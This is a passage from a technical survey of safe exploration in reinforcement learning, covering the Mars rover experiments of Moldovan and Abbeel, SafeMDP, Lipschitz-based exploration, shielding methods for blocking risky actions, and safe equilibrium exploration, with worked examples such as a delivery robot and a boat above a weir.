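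Moldovan and Abbeel prove that their condition is NP-hard to decide, which means that deciding it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known method solves all large cases of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time. Their proof shows that a fast method for deciding the condition could also be used to solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, quickly. In 3SAT, one is given a list of clauses and must decide whether some assignment of truth values makes at least one term true in every clause. Each clause has three terms, and each term is a true-or-false variable or its negation.

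The proof turns such a list into a map. Each clause becomes a row of three states, one for each term, and the rows lie one behind another between a state $S$ and the home state $D$. The agent can leave a state in these rows only if that state's term is true. It knows the clauses but not the values of the variables, and it considers all assignments equally likely.

Suppose the agent plans to go directly from $D$ to $S$ and wait there for the recall. To get home, it must pass through one state in each row, and that state's term must be true. A route home therefore exists in at least one possible world exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution, so deciding whether the plan has any chance of a return means solving 3SAT.

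The difficulty comes from variables that occur in several rows. A true variable may open a state in one row and close one in another row, where the variable appears negated. With 20 variables, there are about a million possible worlds. Moldovan and Abbeel's proof shows that it is hard to check a given plan. They word their theorem as being about whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists, but an agent that can stay at home always has one.

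### A penalty for uncertainty

In an earlier workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel pointed out that when the transition probabilities are known, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which computers solve efficiently. When the probabilities are uncertain, their method still plans with the averages but subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what will happen.

Let $p$ be the average of $P$ over the belief, and let $V(s')$ be the chance of getting home from $s'$, which differs from one possible world to the next. For a given return policy, the averaged model becomes exact if one adds the following correction at each step:

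$$\sum_{s'}E_\beta\big[(P(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a))\,V(s')\big].$$

Computing this requires $V$ in every possible world, which is the hard part. But $V$ is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. The correction is lowest if $V$ is 1 wherever $P$ is below its average and 0 wherever it is above. Moldovan and Abbeel assume this worst case throughout:

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}E_\beta\big[\min\big(0,\;P(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a)\big)\big].$$

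The penalty $\sigma$ is zero for a transition that the agent knows and negative for any other. For the basin with one slope, the exact correction is −0.25 per attempt and the penalty is −0.5. The resulting lower bound $v$ on the chance of getting home satisfies

$$v = -0.5 + 0.5\cdot 1 + 0.5\,v,$$

which gives $v=0$. The true chance is 0.5 and the plain average gave 1, so the bound errs on the safe side, and by a wide margin.

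One of Moldovan and Abbeel's test maps has a milder case, in which the way back crosses a square of unknown height. Five heights are equally likely, and one of them blocks the rover. The true chance of a return is 0.8, and the penalised bound is 0.6. If a single climb has a chance $p$ of being possible, and $p$ is at least one half, the bound is $2p-1$, which counts the risk of failure twice. The agent makes the move if the user sets $\delta$ to 0.6 or lower, although the exact condition would allow it up to 0.8.

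The full algorithm repeats four steps:

- It updates the belief with whatever the agent has just observed.
- It finds the return policy with the highest penalised chance of getting home.
- Among the exploration policies that satisfy the safety level under this bound, it finds the one with the highest reward. The reward includes a bonus for going where the agent can learn something.
- It takes one step and starts again.

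Replanning lets the agent use what it learns. On another test map, the agent at first rejects a move to the south-east because it knows of no return path, then accepts the move after seeing more of the terrain.

The algorithm also treats the agent's current position as home each time it replans, which weakens the guarantee over a long run. At a level of 0.98, each new plan may carry a 2% risk of not returning to where it began. If 35 successive steps each carried the full 2% risk, the chance of being able to return to the original base would be below one half.

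### Two square kilometres of Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method in a simulation based on the Mars Science Laboratory, a NASA rover. Instructions from Earth take 16.6 minutes to arrive. The rover can travel about 20 metres in that time at top speed, so it has to assess some of the terrain on its own.

The map covered an area of 2 km by 1 km that a camera in orbit had measured to within about a quarter of a metre. They divided it into 5,000 squares, each 20 metres wide, and allowed the rover to move between neighbouring squares if the slope was between 45 degrees down and 5 degrees up. In one move, the rover could descend up to 20 metres but climb only 1.75 metres. It started with the orbital measurements and refined them with its own sensors, which were accurate to about 2 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres.

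Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The measure of success was the reduction in the height map's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A larger reduction means the rover learned more.

| Method | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration, level 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 |
| Safe exploration, level 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 |
| Safe exploration, level 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 |
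| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 |

The rover without a constraint learned least, because it soon drove into a crater it could not leave and could then explore only the inside. With the constraint set at a level of 0.98, the rover stayed out of the crater and learned more than twice as much. Exploration methods that follow a novelty bonus have been proven efficient, but the proofs assume ergodicity. They do not apply to a map with craters, where one greedy move can permanently prevent the agent from exploring the rest of the map.

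Among the constrained runs, however, the rover learned more when the constraint was looser. At 0.70, it could cross ground that the other two constrained rovers had to avoid, and it learned over eleven times as much as the unconstrained one. The entropy figure does not measure whether the rover could still have returned at the end, so the table alone does not justify choosing the lowest level. A level of 1.0 was impossible because the rover could never be entirely sure of any height.

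Moldovan and Abbeel also tested the third simpler definition, which applies the constraint to the average transition probabilities. Even at a level of 0.98, it did as badly as using no constraint. The penalty for uncertainty therefore accounts for the improvement, which requires more computing time. Planning at 0.98 took 3.6 times as long per step as planning with no constraint, and 15,000 steps would take about 24 hours at that rate.

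The safety constraint also helped on randomly generated grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, where the agent could climb only one level at a time. The agent uncovered a larger share of the map with the constraint than without it.

### What the rover must know before it moves

In all these simulations the agent could judge a slope before driving onto it. Some ability of this kind is necessary, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no further information cannot tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

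Moldovan and Abbeel supply the missing information with a rule that converts heights into transitions. The agent knows in advance that it can climb slopes of at most 5 degrees, and is uncertain only about the heights. It can then measure a distant square once and learn about every move into and out of that square. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) credits Moldovan and Abbeel with the only earlier method for dynamics that are both unknown and random, but notes that their agent must already know how to compute transitions from the visible attributes of a state.

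The safety rule has to account for whatever can trap the rover. Spirit got stuck because of the material under the surface crust, and a rule based only on slope would have classified that crust as easy to cross.

### Known moves on unknown ground

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) uses the same region of Mars but makes different assumptions about what the agent knows. Its method, SafeMDP, assumes that the agent knows exactly where each move leads but doesn't know the safety value of each place or move, which has to stay above a threshold $h$.

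For the rover, SafeMDP treats Mars as flat, so that every move reaches its target, and accounts for the unknown heights in the safety value. Trying to climb too steep a slope then counts as a violation that may damage the rover, whereas in Moldovan and Abbeel's simulation the move simply fails. The uncertainty about the ground is much the same in both, but moving it out of the dynamics reduces the computation, because SafeMDP does not have to solve a large linear program at every step.

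The agent judges places it has not visited by assuming that the safety value changes smoothly from place to place. Turchetta and colleagues model this value as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each place an estimate and a margin of error based on nearby measurements. They also assume a known limit $L$, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the value can change with distance. Suppose the threshold is 4, the value at some place is at least 6, and $L$ is 0.5 per metre. Every place within 4 metres then has a value of at least 4 and is safe.

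The agent starts from a small set of places known to be safe and adds a new one only if it passes three tests:

- Its safety value must be above the threshold, according to the measurements so far.
- The agent must be able to reach it in one step from the safe set.
- There must be a way back to the safe set that passes only through places that are themselves above the threshold.

Within the safe set, the agent travels to the most uncertain place from which a favorable measurement could enlarge the set. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, the agent never violates the threshold and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. This guarantee is stronger than Moldovan and Abbeel's because it covers the whole run at once and includes full exploration.

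In the experiment, they used narrower margins of error than the proof requires, so like Moldovan and Abbeel, they aimed for safety only in each round. They say that a guarantee over many steps makes the agent very cautious, because every step beyond the known safe set uses up part of the permitted risk. They also had to tune the statistical model to get both safety and reasonable coverage.

The map measured 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares, and included a hill too steep to climb and a crater with no way out. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach. Without the test for whether it could return, the rover soon got stuck. Without the safety threshold, every place counted as reachable because the map was assumed to be flat, and the rover crossed the rim of the crater and then attempted an unsafe move. Another variant kept both tests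 but ignored which measurements would enlarge the safe set. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

### Unknown moves with a limit on surprises

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models*, object that SafeMDP starts from known transitions and a ready-made safety value, both of which are hard to obtain in an unfamiliar environment. Their agent has neither. As in Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, a state is safe if the agent can return from it, here to an initial set of safe states that the agent already knows how to move around in.

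The transition function is unknown but deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The agent again relies on smoothness, this time of the dynamics, to limit the possible results of actions it hasn't tried. Bıyık and colleagues assume two known constants. $L_s$ limits how far apart the results of one action can be from two nearby states, and $L_a$ does the same for two similar actions from one state. Each observed transition therefore confines the result of an untried action to a region around the observed result. With several observations, the result must lie where all these regions overlap. An action is safe if every state in the overlap is safe.

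Their first test environment is a robot that jumps along a line. The ground is firm between −3 and 3, gets muddier further out, and holds the robot fast from 9 onwards in either direction. Here $L_s$ is 3. Suppose the robot knows that a jump of −3 from position 3 lands it at 0. From position 4, which is one unit further out, the same jump must land within three units of 0, and so on firm ground. The robot can therefore count position 4 as safe without having been there. (It would in fact land at 1.5, because the mud shortens the jump.)

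The guarantee can fail if the constants are set too low. If $L_s$ were 0.5, the same calculation for position 9 would place the landing within three units of 0, and the robot would count position 9 as safe even though it could never leave. Setting the constants too high only makes the robot less efficient, because the regions become larger and it needs more observations to rule out danger.

In the simulation, a robot that jumped at random got stuck after a few actions. The safe methods differed mainly in speed, and the fastest was to choose the actions expected to remove the most uncertainty about the dynamics as a whole. Choosing actions directly to enlarge the safe set worked well at first and then stalled. In a second environment, with hills and short jumps, a robot using this method stayed near one edge of the safe region and hardly explored the other side. Random jumping did no harm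 there, because the slopes near the middle carried the robot back, and it even reduced uncertainty faster than choosing at random among the safe actions.

Both environments have only one dimension. The boundary of the safe set grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the agent must explore it bit by bit because the method extrapolates only as far as the constants justify. Bıyık and colleagues say that extending the method to random dynamics, or learning the constants along the way, would mean giving up its absolute guarantee.

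An agent that enlarges a safe set step by step also cannot find good regions beyond dangerous ground. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) states explicitly that an agent cannot discover safe policies that are cut off from those already known to be safe, unless it tries policies that may be unsafe. The rover would not explore a plateau that it could reach only by crossing a crater, even if the plateau itself were safe.

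Plaut and colleagues design an agent that asks a mentor what to do when a situation is unfamiliar. It, too, assumes that what it has learned in one state applies to similar states, less reliably the more they differ. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its requests for help become ever rarer, even if some errors are irreversible and the agent never sees the same state twice. This guarantee, too, weakens exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

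## Shields: blocking actions with a given transition model

A shield works backwards from the failure states, whereas the rover methods work outwards from a place known to be safe. An engineer supplies a transition model, and a program uses it to compute which actions could end in failure. The shield then blocks or replaces those actions when the agent tries to take them. The agent itself can still learn without a model.

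### Six squares and an open shaft

Consider a delivery robot on a floor of six squares. Square 5 is an open lift shaft and the only failure state.

| 1: start | 2: wet floor | 3: charging station |
|---|---|---|
| 4: dry floor | 5: open shaft | 6: dry floor |

At each step the robot must move to a neighbouring square, except at the charging station, where it can stand still. Whichever way it moves from square 2, it has at least a 10% chance of ending up in the shaft.

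The program marks the shaft and then works backwards, as in the search for supercritical states under the 2008 definitions. It marks square 2 because every action there might lead into the shaft. It leaves squares 1 and 4 unmarked because the robot can move back and forth between them forever. The shield permits an action only if none of its possible next squares is marked.

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, write the calculation as

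$$\mathcal U_h=\mathcal U_{h+1}\cup\{s:\ \Delta(s,a)\cap\mathcal U_{h+1}\neq\emptyset\ \text{ for every action } a\}.$$

Here $\Delta(s,a)$ is the set of states that may follow action $a$ in state $s$. The calculation works backward from the last step of a run, $H$, where $\mathcal U_H$ is the set of failure states. If the run has no fixed end, the calculation continues until the set $\mathcal U$ stops growing.

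This shield keeps the robot out of the shaft but also stops it from reaching the charging station, because the only route there crosses square 2.

Now suppose the water spreads to square 4, so that moving up from there has a 1% chance of ending in the shaft. Square 4 is then marked. Square 1 is dry, but it is marked too because all its neighbours are marked. The shield therefore blocks every action at the start.

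### Allowing a stated risk

To allow some risk, the program replaces the marks with numbers. Let $V(s)$ be the lowest probability of ever falling down the shaft that any policy can achieve from square $s$. It is 1 in the shaft, and elsewhere

$$V(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The program sets $V$ to 0 everywhere except in the shaft and applies the equation until the values stop changing. With both wet squares, $V$ is 10% in squares 1 and 2, and 10.9% in square 4. The table shows the risk of each action if the robot behaves as safely as possible afterwards.

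| Action | Risk | Zero-risk shield | Shield with a 15% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 10% | blocks | permits |
| From 1 to 4 | 10.9% | blocks | permits |
| From 2 to 3 | 10% | blocks | permits |
| From 2 to 1 | 19% | blocks | blocks |
| From 4 to 1 | 10.9% | blocks | permits |
| From 4 to 5 | 100% | blocks | blocks |

The robot can now reach the charging station. However, the 15% limit applies to each action separately and ignores earlier risks. Each trip from square 1 to square 4 and back carries a 1% risk, and the shield permits all of these moves. If the robot makes six such trips before the crossing, the total risk is 15.3%, and with a hundred trips it is 67%.

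### A water tank and a submarine

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They treat the backward calculation as a game in which the environment may produce any outcome that the model allows. The shield permits an action if the agent can still avoid failure whatever happens next. Designers write the safety rules in temporal logic, a notation that can also express rules about the order of events.

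One of their examples is a 100-litre hot water tank. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The agent has to save heating energy without being told how energy use depends on the water level.

The shield does not need to account for energy use. It prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and any level above 99 counts as too full in the model. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. The combined rules and tank model form a game with 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

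Other experiments used equally simple models:

- For robots on grids of 9 by 9 and 15 by 9 squares, the shield had an exact map. Computing it took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds.
- For a simulated car, the shield received only which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.
- In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield used the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers on board. It read them from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen.

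The shielded agents committed no violations and did at least as well at their tasks as unshielded ones. In most cases they also learned faster.

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. With replacement, the agent's own policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. The substitute action can also be a poor one for the task. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot may oscillate or get stuck at the edge of the safe region. Their shield simulates several steps ahead, including its own interventions, and looks for a safe action that also helps with the task.

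All this depends on the model being correct. If the tank's pipe could deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could make the tank overflow. In the game, any event that the model rules out counts as a win for the agent, so the calculation doesn't account for what happens after such an event. Alshiekh and colleagues say the "main downside" of their approach is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. They argue that this need is unavoidable wherever the permitted actions depend on the state.

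### Pac-Man without the dots

Ghosts in the arcade game Pac-Man move partly at random, so a shield that allows only risk-free actions may block every move. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore compares each action with the safest one available. Its δ-shield permits an action if δ times the action's risk is no more than the risk of the safest action. At δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. With δ = 0.8, the robot in square 1 could take either action, because 0.8 times 10.9% is less than 10%.

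Jansen and colleagues watched ghosts in small mazes and counted how often the ghosts took each path, depending on roughly where Pac-Man was. They then applied these frequencies to larger mazes, without giving the shield the ghosts' rules.

The model leaves out the dots that Pac-Man eats, because they affect the score but not the danger. Each dot would double the number of states, since it can be either present or eaten. Without the dots, the model of the classic maze has about $10^{12}$ states instead of $10^{50}$. Even so, Jansen and colleagues had to compute the shield piece by piece, ignoring ghosts too far away to matter.

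They also looked only ten steps ahead, because errors in the learned ghost model accumulate over longer periods and the probability of being caught in the long run is often 1 anyway. The table gives results from 300 training games per maze.

| Maze and ghosts | Games won without / with shield | Average score without / with shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 4% / 84% | −360 / 535 | 10 minutes |
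| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 4% / 40% | −196 / 254 | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1% / 7% | −221 / −41 | 61 minutes |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 0% / 0% | −129 / 340 | 5.5 hours |

In the largest maze, Pac-Man survived longer and ate more dots but never won. Looking ten steps ahead does not prevent three or four ghosts from surrounding it. In a second test, with forklifts in a warehouse, shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

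Leaving out the dots is safe only if they don't affect the ghosts. If the ghosts sped up once half the dots were gone, the shield would underestimate the danger from then on. A zero-risk shield needs only the possible successor states, but a probabilistic shield also needs probabilities that are accurate or at least overestimate the danger. Jansen and colleagues also assume that ghosts behave the same way in a large maze as in a small one.

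### What a probabilistic shield can guarantee

A δ-shield would also allow the robot to keep going back and forth between squares 1 and 4. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can lead to failure with high probability, because they calculate the risk of each choice assuming the safest behaviour afterwards. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, May 2026) examines what such shields guarantee.

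Heck and colleagues consider two properties of shields. A shield is safe if it keeps the total probability of failure within the limit for every agent, and fully permissive if it never interferes with an agent that would stay within the limit without it. The zero-risk shield has both properties when the limit is zero. A δ-shield does not guarantee that the total probability of failure stays within any particular limit. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, they prove that there are environments where no shield can have both properties.

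Their proof uses only five states. Suppose a lift takes a robot to the second or third floor with equal probability, and on each floor the robot can either stay safe or take an action certain to destroy it. The probability of destruction must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the destructive action on only one of the two floors meets this limit, but a policy that takes it on both always destroys the robot.

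When the robot is about to take the reckless action on the second floor, there is no way to tell from the run so far what it would have done on the third. The shield may interfere with an acceptable policy if it steps in, but if it never steps in on either floor, it allows the worst policy.

Heck and colleagues therefore settle for a shield that is as permissive as it can be while remaining safe. Their online version begins by permitting only the safest actions. After each run, it checks the choices the agent proposed and adds one if even the worst policy the enlarged shield allows would stay within the limit. The additions must wait until the next run, because otherwise the shield would permit the reckless action on whichever floor the robot happened to reach.

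The table compares three shields for an agent trained only for reward. Its δ-shield is a variant that limits the difference between an action's risk and the lowest risk, instead of their ratio.

| Environment | Limit on failure | Zero-risk shield: actions allowed | δ-shield variant: failure / actions allowed | Online shield: failure / actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 15 states | 10% | 2% | 0% / 2% | 10% / 20% |
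| Slippery corridor, 15 states | 20% | 2% | 12.5% / 74% | 12.5% / 94% |
| Power management, 797 states | 1% | 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 1% / 79% |
| Drone delivery, 1,859 states | 20% | 21% | 24% / 100% | 16% / 54% |

On the power management task, the δ-shield variant had no effect, and the agent failed almost half the time against a limit of 1%. The original δ-shield was too strict in these environments and blocked every risky action. It compares an action's risk with the lowest possible risk, which is 0 because each environment has a policy that never fails.

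The new shields need a complete and correct model, and the largest model tested had 87,000 states. The shields also need data on what the agent tends to do. In most tests, it took about 40,000 additions to this data before the shield was nearly as permissive as it would become.

### Several candidate models

An engineer who doesn't know which model is correct may still be able to list candidates that include it. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent take only actions that are safe under every model on the list. After each step, the agent discards the models that contradict what it has just observed, so more actions become available as the list gets shorter.

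In the turbine example, the list might contain the humming factors 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. Holding the fuel at 0.60 for one step, with the humming at its minimum of 0.12, is harmless under all three. The predicted humming is 0.137, 0.144 and 0.151 respectively, so one accurate measurement identifies the right factor. Fulton and Platzer also have a version that seeks out such informative actions if they are safe under all remaining models.

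Each model consists of equations of motion, a controller and a computer-checked proof that the controller keeps the system safe if the equations hold. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent never enters an unsafe state if an accurate model is on the list and there is always an action that is safe under all the remaining models. If the turbine list contained only 1.8 and 1.9, the measurement would eliminate both. Fulton and Platzer's basic algorithm would then permit every action, because no restrictions would be left.

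In a test on a simulated cruise control whose acceleration was off by an unknown factor, the method had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method that started from a single model had 204. In another test, a car had to cross an intersection and then pass a pedestrian who might step into the road.

### Probabilities known only as intervals

An engineer often knows which successors are possible but not how likely they are. The engineer can estimate the probabilities by trying each action many times, but the trials may miss a possible successor. If someone tests a move from square 2 twenty times in a simulator, there is a 12% chance of seeing no slide, and a shield based on that frequency would treat the crossing as free of risk.

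*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses an interval for each transition probability and assumes the worst values within it. After twenty trials without a slide, a standard 95% interval for the probability of sliding runs from 0 to 16.8%, so a shield with a 15% limit would not let the robot cross. After 2,000 trials with 200 slides, the interval runs from about 9% to 11%, and the shield would let the robot cross.

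Their shield also limits repeated small risks by keeping a budget, which starts at 15%. Each time the robot leaves square 4 without falling, the budget shrinks, to 14.1% after one trip and 10.6% after five. The shield blocks a sixth trip because it would leave less than the 10% needed to cross square 2.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy obeying the shield stays within the limit under the worst-case probabilities, and that the shield allows every safe policy. This is compatible with the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues because the agent must divide its budget among the possible successors before it knows which one will occur. In the lift example, it would have to decide in advance to be reckless on one floor and careful on the other.

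The guarantee for the real system holds with the same confidence as the intervals, which was 95% overall in the experiments. No number of trials alone can show that a transition is impossible, so the engineer must either supply the list of possible successor states or state a minimum probability for any transition that exists.

In tests on media streaming, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. Shields based on plain frequencies often broke the limit when samples were few. The interval shields stayed within the limit, but with too few samples the intervals were sometimes too wide to build a shield. The proof is stronger evidence than the measured safety rates, which come from only 15 evaluation episodes for each of three training runs.

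Sampling every action in every state requires a simulator that can start in any state, or a real system on which failures do not matter. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead computes its intervals from a fixed set of past records. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gathers the data while the agent trains and recomputes the shield as the intervals narrow, but it still requires knowing which transitions are possible.

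A strict shield can then prevent the agent from collecting the data that would relax it. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a shield that uses the upper bound blocks the action, so the interval never narrows. Brorholt and colleagues also consider an optimistic shield that uses the lower bound. It allows the agent to learn more, but taking the action violates the limit if the true risk is above 20%.

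An agent that starts with no list of possible successors cannot avoid violations. Xiong and colleagues propose an agent that at first treats every action as safe and adds successors to its list as it observes them. Its violations become rarer over time, and no method can do better in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

### Where a shield is practical

A shield is feasible when the dangerous part of the problem has few states and follows known rules, as with the valve and the tank, even if the full task is far larger. The Seaquest agent learned from screen images, but its shield needed only a few quantities. On a real submarine, sensors would have to supply those quantities, and the guarantee would depend on the sensors' accuracy.

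Shielding stops being feasible when nobody can say which features of the world matter for safety, or when those features produce too many states to list. Interval methods reach their limits even sooner. At 20,000 samples per state-action pair, a system with 1,000 states and four actions would need 80 million samples. A walking robot has dozens of continuous joint angles and speeds, so there is no short list of states to work backward through. Researchers instead use dynamics learned from data, for example with Gaussian processes, or a learned critic that estimates the risk directly.

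## Learning the dynamics only from inside the safe region

An agent that has to learn its own dynamics model needs the model to work out where it can safely go, but it can collect data for the model only where it already knows it is safe. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) conclude that such an agent can progress only until it reaches an equilibrium, where the safe region cannot grow without a better model and the model cannot improve without a larger safe region.

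They assume a deterministic environment, where a function $f$ gives the one state $f(s,a)$ that follows action $a$ in state $s$. The agent does not know $f$, and it must never enter a failure state during or after training. It can begin a run in any state, but it cannot end a run early to avoid an accident.

### A boat above a weir

For example, suppose a small survey boat is on a river. Its positions run from 0, at the mooring, to 10, the only failure state, where it goes over a weir. The current gets stronger towards the weir. Each minute, the boat can either run its motor upstream at full power or drift.

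If the agent knew nothing about the river, any move from any position might take the boat over the weir. Yang and colleagues consider safe exploration "almost impossible" without a prior model, because the agent could only learn which transitions are dangerous by making them.

The prior knowledge takes the form of an uncertain model $\hat f$, which gives a set of possible successor states for each state and action. Suppose the boat's operators know that a minute of motoring moves it at most three positions upstream and at most two downstream. From position 4, the set is then 1 to 6. They have also tried the motor at positions 0, 1 and 2, and each time the boat ended up at the mooring. An uncertain model is calibrated if every set contains the true successor:

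$$f(s,a)\in\hat f(s,a)\quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

As in a zero-risk shield, only the possible successors matter, not their probabilities.

A set of state-action pairs $Z$ is a feasible zone if it contains no failure states and every successor state that $\hat f$ allows from a pair in $Z$ also has at least one action in $Z$. An agent that keeps to these pairs can continue forever without a violation. The boat's zone includes motoring from position 2 but not drifting from there, because the current might carry the boat to a place where the motor is too weak.

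At the start, the largest feasible zone consists of motoring from positions 0, 1 and 2. It excludes motoring from position 3, which might take the boat to 5, then to 7, and eventually over the weir.

### Ruling out successors from a distance

The boat could repeat its three known moves forever and learn nothing new. To enlarge the safe region, it has to rule out some outcomes of moves it has never tried.

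Yang and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose $Z$ is the largest feasible zone under one uncertain model, and a second model allows a larger zone. Under the first model, at least one of the added pairs must have a possible successor outside the larger zone, since otherwise the larger zone would already have been feasible. The second model must exclude that successor, so it is more precise than the first about a pair outside $Z$, even though all the data come from inside $Z$.

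They conclude that the dynamics must be continuous in some sense, so that what happens in one place limits what can happen nearby. The proof shows only that data from one place must provide information about others, and continuity is not the only assumption that allows this. In the turbine example with three candidate humming factors, one harmless measurement at a fuel of 0.60 also determined what would happen at 0.95. But that requires an engineer who can list candidate equations that include the right one, which is a stronger assumption than continuity.

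Like Bıyık and colleagues, Yang and colleagues rely on a Lipschitz condition, here with a single constant $L$ that limits how fast the results of moves can change with state and action. In the boat example, $L$ is 2. Motoring from position 2 leads to 0, and position 3 is one position away from 2, so motoring from 3 must lead to within two positions of 0. This rules out 3, 4 and 5, which the prior model allowed, and leaves 0, 1 and 2. All three are in the zone, so the agent can add position 3 before the boat has been there.

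Position 4 is two positions from 2, so motoring from 4 will at worst hold the boat in place, and the agent can add this position too. Motoring from 5 could take the boat as far downstream as 6, and the agent cannot yet rule out that the current would carry it from there to the weir.

### Taking turns

The method, called safe equilibrium exploration, alternates between two steps:

- It computes the largest feasible zone under the current uncertain model.
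- It tries every action in that zone and replaces each set there with the successor it observed. Outside the zone, it removes the successors that no longer fit.

The first step uses a function $G$ that measures how soon a failure could happen. If $N$ is the number of steps until failure when the agent chooses the best actions and the worst successor in each set always occurs, then $G=\gamma^N$. In a failure state $G$ is 1, and elsewhere it satisfies

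$$G(s,a)=\gamma\max_{s'\in\hat f(s,a)}\ \min_{a'}G(s',a').$$

The pairs for which $G$ is 0 form the largest feasible zone. The equation resembles Hans and colleagues' equation for the lowest future reward, but the discount factor $\gamma$ gives it a single solution, so an iterative solver can start from any guess.

Suppose the motor on the real river takes the boat from 3 to 1 and from 4 to 3, and just holds it in place at 5. From 6, even with the motor at full power, the current carries the boat to 7, then to 9, then over the weir. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the true dynamics, $G$ is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, for motoring from 6, and 0 for motoring from 5.

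The agent learns part of this in its second round, when it tries the motor at positions 3 and 4. Since motoring from 4 leads to 3, motoring from 5 can take the boat no further than 5, and the agent adds position 5. After trying the motor there, it still cannot rule out that the boat would go from 6 to 7 and on to the weir, so it stops. In this case it has found every safe position.

Yang and colleagues prove that each round can only shrink the sets and enlarge the zone. If there are finitely many states and actions, the process ends after finitely many rounds. The zone is then the largest the model allows, and the model is the most precise that data from the zone allow.

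The result depends heavily on $L$. The true constant for the boat is 2, and the table shows what happens if the agent assumes a different value.

| Assumed $L$ | Positions in the zone, round by round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0–2 | Exploration stops at once |
| 3 | 0–2, 0–3, 0–4 | The agent misses position 5 |
| 2 | 0–2, 0–4, 0–5 | The agent finds every safe position |
| 1 | 0–2, 0–9 | The boat goes over the weir |

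With $L=1$, the agent concludes from its first three moves that motoring from position 9, right beside the weir, can lead no further than position 7, and the uncertain model is then no longer calibrated.

Even with the correct constant, the final zone can be smaller than the truly safe one. Some uncertainty may remain about moves just outside the zone, and the agent cannot try them to find out. The agent will probably also miss any safe region that is separate from the one where it starts, like the rover that cannot cross a crater to reach a safe plateau.

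### Why exact pruning is hard

For the boat, comparing each possible successor with the observed moves is enough. In larger problems, comparing moves two at a time can fail to rule out a false successor, because the successor may be compatible with at least one result of every other move while those results are incompatible with each other.

Yang and colleagues describe the problem as a graph. Each possible transition is a point, and a line joins two points if their transitions belong to different state-action pairs and could both be true given $L$. A complete description of the dynamics consists of one point for each of the $N$ pairs, all joined to each other, which is called a clique of size $N$. A successor should stay in the model only if the point for its transition belongs to such a clique. Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size is NP-hard, like checking a return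 plan for the rover, and they know of no efficient method for graphs of this kind.

Their program uses a simpler test, which removes a transition if some other state-action pair has no successor compatible with it. If $L$ is large enough, the test never removes the true successor, so the agent stays safe. But it can leave the sets larger and the zone smaller than necessary.

Even the simpler test is slow, with a worst-case running time that grows with $(NM)^3$, where $M$ is the size of the largest set. One of the tasks has 6,355 state-action pairs with up to 13 successors each, so the bound is about 560 trillion steps for a system with only two dimensions.

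### How much of the safe zone the agent finds

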